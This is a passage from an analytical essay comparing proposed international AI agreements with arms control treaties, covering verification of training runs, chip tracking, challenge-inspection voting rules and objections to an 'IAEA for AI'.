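This is a reasonable outcome for a body with such weak founding rules. The members still share a basic list, and a smaller group can adopt stricter controls when it wants to. Those controls work only if the smaller group makes enough of the product that buyers can't simply get it elsewhere. Wassenaar has little bearing on whether agreements need inspectors, though, because the other members could see Russia's vetoes but had no way around them.

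### Is verification essential?

That leaves Biopreparat as the main evidence for the paper's first lesson. Wasil and colleagues write that the BWC failed to detect the programme because it had no robust verification and relied on states to report on themselves. But Iran was under IAEA inspection when an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002. People outside the inspection system revealed both programmes, so the two cases give little support to the idea that inspectors are good at finding what a state hides.

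The cases differ much more in what happened next. IAEA inspectors could go to Iran, and the agency's Board acted on what they found. BWC members had Pasechnik's account, but the treaty gave them no right to enter Soviet laboratories. By the paper's dates, Biopreparat continued for two more years and ended in the same year as the Soviet Union. Inspection was therefore most useful after the secret was out, because it turned an accusation into a finding that other governments could act on.

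The nature of biology may explain both why the BWC has no inspectors and why its members missed Biopreparat. If Mahley was right, inspectors would have found little. Comparing the BWC with the nuclear and chemical agreements would then tell us much more about how germs differ from uranium and nerve gas than about what inspectors add.

I don't think that can be the whole explanation.

Over 50 governments wanted the protocol, so the lack of inspectors was partly a political choice. Biopreparat was also a programme of 50,000 people, far larger than the small, well-hidden efforts that are hardest to find. Inspectors with a right to visit suspected sites would have had a fair chance of noticing something wrong, and a Soviet refusal to admit them would also have been informative.

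The BWC's wider record also casts doubt on the word "essential". Biological weapons did not become widespread in the half-century after the treaty took effect, although many commentators had feared they would, and CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit. That is hard to prove, since armies may have avoided these weapons because they are difficult to control. Still, a treaty with no verification may have helped keep the number of countries with such weapons low, even though it failed completely to restrain the Soviet Union.

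The evidence supports a narrower lesson than the paper's. Routine inspection is worthwhile where the technology needs a limited number of recognisable facilities, as chemical weapons do. A right to investigate a specific suspicion is useful even where routine inspection is impractical, because defectors, opponents and spies will sometimes reveal where to look. The 2001 draft combined both, so when the United States rejected it, largely over the problems of declarations and routine visits, the BWC was left without the investigations too.

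## What would an AI agreement built on these lessons look like, and does the comparison hold?

Wasil considers three kinds of AI agreement in the 2024 paper and his essay two months later. The United States and China could sign a two-party treaty that borrows from START. A larger group of countries could create an agency like the IAEA or the OPCW, with permanent seats or extra votes for the countries that lead in AI. Or governments could set up a joint laboratory to do the riskiest research in one highly secure place, and ban such research everywhere else. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute when Wasil was writing, calls this the "Island model". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has backed a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

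The laboratory would need as much checking as the two treaties, because someone would have to verify that the ban holds outside it. Wasil and co-authors also don't say who would control what the laboratory built, and governments would surely want to settle that before giving up their own projects.

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the November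 understanding limits training runs or lets anyone inspect a data centre.

### Buying time

In his November 2024 essay, Wasil argues that an AI agreement need not be permanent. States tend to comply well for long periods and then fall out, so he thinks it unrealistic to expect constant compliance. The agreement is meant to give researchers time to learn how to build and control advanced AI safely. Hogarth's island might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on tension between the great powers, their spending on verification and enforcement, and technical breakthroughs.

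This standard is sensible, and it is fairer to New START, which provided about nine years of inspections before the pandemic. But the parties to an AI agreement could keep buying chips while it was in force and start an enormous training run the day it lapsed.

One draft treaty tries to deal with this by letting its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Peter Barnett, one of Wasil's co-authors in 2024, helped write. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

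### What the other lessons would mean for AI

The OPCW reserves some of each region's Council seats for the states with the most advanced chemical industries. An AI agency could copy the rule, but most of the regional seats would go to countries with no leading AI developer, and some of the most important places for AI are chip makers. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the three-way arrangement with the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors.

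Privacy is a harder problem for AI than for missiles, because someone with enough access to a data centre could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Wasil and colleagues accept that states may justifiably protect weights and some details of their algorithms. One option they mention is hardware that alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code, so that inspectors see less of everything else. They also expect states to tolerate more intrusion as AI comes to seem more dangerous, which suggests that a first agreement would allow only limited inspection.

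New START was hard to apply to hypersonic weapons, and the BWC to synthetic biology. An AI agreement would go out of date much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a limit of 10^24 operations, left unchanged for three years, would then permit systems as capable as those that need 27 times as much computation today. Their draft agreement therefore lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. Wasil and colleagues rely more on technical staff, but suspect that good people won't want to join an agency that only polices others.

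Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe and useful applications of AI as a benefit of membership. This may be a weak inducement, since countries can already buy AI services or download capable models. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would reserve something scarcer for members. Only they could own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make the chips, and by default they would refuse to sell either to outsiders. This is closer to a threat than a benefit, but it is probably a better reason to join than shared applications.

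Wasil and colleagues leave open what an AI agency could do by itself to enforce an agreement, and how far it would depend on the Security Council or on individual states. The Council would be little use in the cases that matter most, because the United States and China both have vetoes. Enforcement against either country would depend on what the other was prepared to do.

### How inspectors would check

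*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, the companion paper from August 2024, covers ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. It extends the term "national technical means" to include whistleblowers and financial records as well as satellites.

| Group | What it needs | Methods | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | No consent from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | The IAEA plans inspections with satellite images |
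| Access-dependent | The suspected state's permission | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | New START's 18 inspections a year |
| Hardware-dependent | Agreed rules on chip design | Chip location tracking, chips that report forbidden uses | Nvidia graphics chips that detected cryptocurrency mining |

Every method has gaps. Those in the first group can find a large facility but are poor at showing what software it runs. Inspections reveal far more but require the state's consent. The hardware methods need further research, and the advanced chips already in use were made without them. Wasil and co-authors propose combining methods so that one can detect what another misses.

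*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later paper by Baker and co-authors, makes this more precise by dividing verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a state's declared computing was what the state said it was, and that there was no large-scale undeclared computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Satellite images, which come first in the 2024 study's list, are only a supplement. The technical layers need much more research before anyone could depend on them, so an agreement signed soon would rely heavily on people.

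Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites. They also argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for a large training run.

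The newest contribution, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is by Chinese and Western researchers. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust. This matters because a monitoring device designed in one country would look like a spying device to the other.

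Governments have to choose between physical inspection, which is ready now but intrusive, and methods that would protect secrets better but are mostly unfinished.

### An illustration: one suspected training run

Suppose states have agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations. Electricity use and chip purchases suggest that one of them is partway through a run three times that size, which will finish in four months. The rules below are those of the five existing agreements, applied unchanged to AI.

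Under IAEA rules, inspectors would ask to see the data centre and report to the Board. The Board could find the state in breach by a majority of those voting, which would be 18 if all 35 members voted and 13 if ten abstained. The Board could then refer the state to the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The process would stall there if the state were a permanent member or had one as a close ally. It could stall earlier if the state kept the inspectors out, though the Board could still condemn the refusal.

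The OPCW's rules make it easier to get inspectors into a site. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it within 12 hours. But a state has to make the request, and none ever has. It is also harder to act on what inspectors find. The Council needs 28 votes to demand that a state fix a violation, so 14 members could block the demand by abstaining. Any heavier penalty again depends on the Security Council.

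In an agreement modelled on START, the accuser and the accused would be the only two members. Under START I, each side could make routine inspections and short-notice inspections of suspect activities, so the accuser might be able to inspect the suspected activity if the accused still honoured the treaty. The complaint would then go to the joint commission, where the accused could block any decision because both sides must agree. The accuser could then only retaliate or start a large run of its own.

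Wassenaar's rules would hardly apply, because the arrangement covers exports and the state has exported nothing. Its 42 members could tighten the common controls on AI chips if all of them agreed, including the accused state if it were a member. Any member could restrict its own sales immediately, but the chips for this run are already in place.

Under the BWC's rules, the accuser could ask for consultations, but the accused could deny everything, and nobody would have a right to visit its facilities. A member could also complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

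A negotiator could do better by combining the OPCW's voting rule for starting an inspection with the IAEA's for reaching a finding, but the process could still be too slow. The OPCW took four years to suspend Syria after the attacks at Al-Lataminah, and this training run would finish in four months. The state would then have a trained model that it could copy, and no later vote could undo that.

### What the draft treaty borrows

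Scher and colleagues avoid some of this delay by requiring permission before a training run starts. Their draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth the size of the largest runs in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so an unapproved run would be a violation from its first day.

Each article of the proposed agreement draws on precedents. The preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the governing council is modelled on the IAEA's Board. The precedents for numerical limits are the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of warships, and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The ban on interfering with other countries' satellites comes from Cold War missile treaties. The idea that each side should verify compliance for itself comes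 from START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the procedure for disputes and challenge inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft drops the best feature of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which is that the accused state cannot block one alone. Under the convention, that state has no vote and would need 31 other members to stop the inspection. In the draft, the governing council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues may have judged that neither country would sign anything stronger. They compensate by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects, and by stationing inspectors at declared sites.

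The draft also allows "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Members would promise not to retaliate. The precedents cited include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, an unfortunate choice because inspectors have been shut out of the bombed sites ever since. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

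### Objections to the comparison

Most of the debate concerns an "IAEA for AI", a model that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has favoured. Wasil's essay itself raises one of the main objections. Countries founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger, but AI has had no such shock, and experts still disagree about whether AI's worst risks are real.

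Baker and co-authors reply that a shock may come, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or an alarming experiment. They note that the Cuban Missile Crisis led even bitter rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Nuclear history also fits the objection imperfectly, since the IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombings. Scher and colleagues add that states have banned blinding laser weapons by treaty without waiting for a catastrophe. That example is weak evidence, since armies gave up little by renouncing those lasers and would give up a great deal by renouncing advanced AI. The objection seems right about the present, which is a reason to expect no strong treaty soon but also to have the inspection methods ready.

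A second complaint is that inspectors can't measure software the way they weigh uranium. The usual answer is to count chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks this concentration makes computing easier to monitor than nuclear technology, since there is one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers.

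This is a good answer for new chips and the largest data centres, but it gets weaker with time because China is building its own supply chain and algorithms do more with the same hardware each year. Brundage himself expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would find it much harder to track the top hundred. Counting chips also doesn't cover models that developers have already released for anyone to download.

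The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason for doubt. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they observe that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why some arms control agreements work and others fail. The outcome also depends on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the wider economy. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. AI does badly on both counts, since the same chips can serve a hospital or an army, and inspectors could see what both are doing.

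A limit on the size of training runs solves half of this problem because, if it covers everybody, inspectors don't need to decide whether a run is military. They still have to inspect the run, though, which could expose secrets. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites. This is understandable, but rivals will be most suspicious of those sites.

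The last objection, drawn from the case of Iran, is Brundage's conclusion that an AI agency would be useful but not sufficient. He wrote his essay during a bombing campaign, and observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions and that "bombs are still falling". In his view an AI agency would need access to data centres and a reputation for neutrality, and the IAEA largely had such a reputation and comparable access to nuclear sites. An AI agency could assure rivals that everyone was meeting a minimum safety standard, but it couldn't tell them what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

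Brundage also sees a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors of AI companies might likewise know the size of every big data centre but miss that a company had switched off a vital safety feature. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up.

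Brundage also thinks it plausible that the 2015 deal would have prevented the crisis if it had still been in force. On that view, Iran is weak evidence against inspection but much stronger evidence that a good inspection system can't preserve an agreement once a major power wants to leave. An AI agreement would depend on two major powers.
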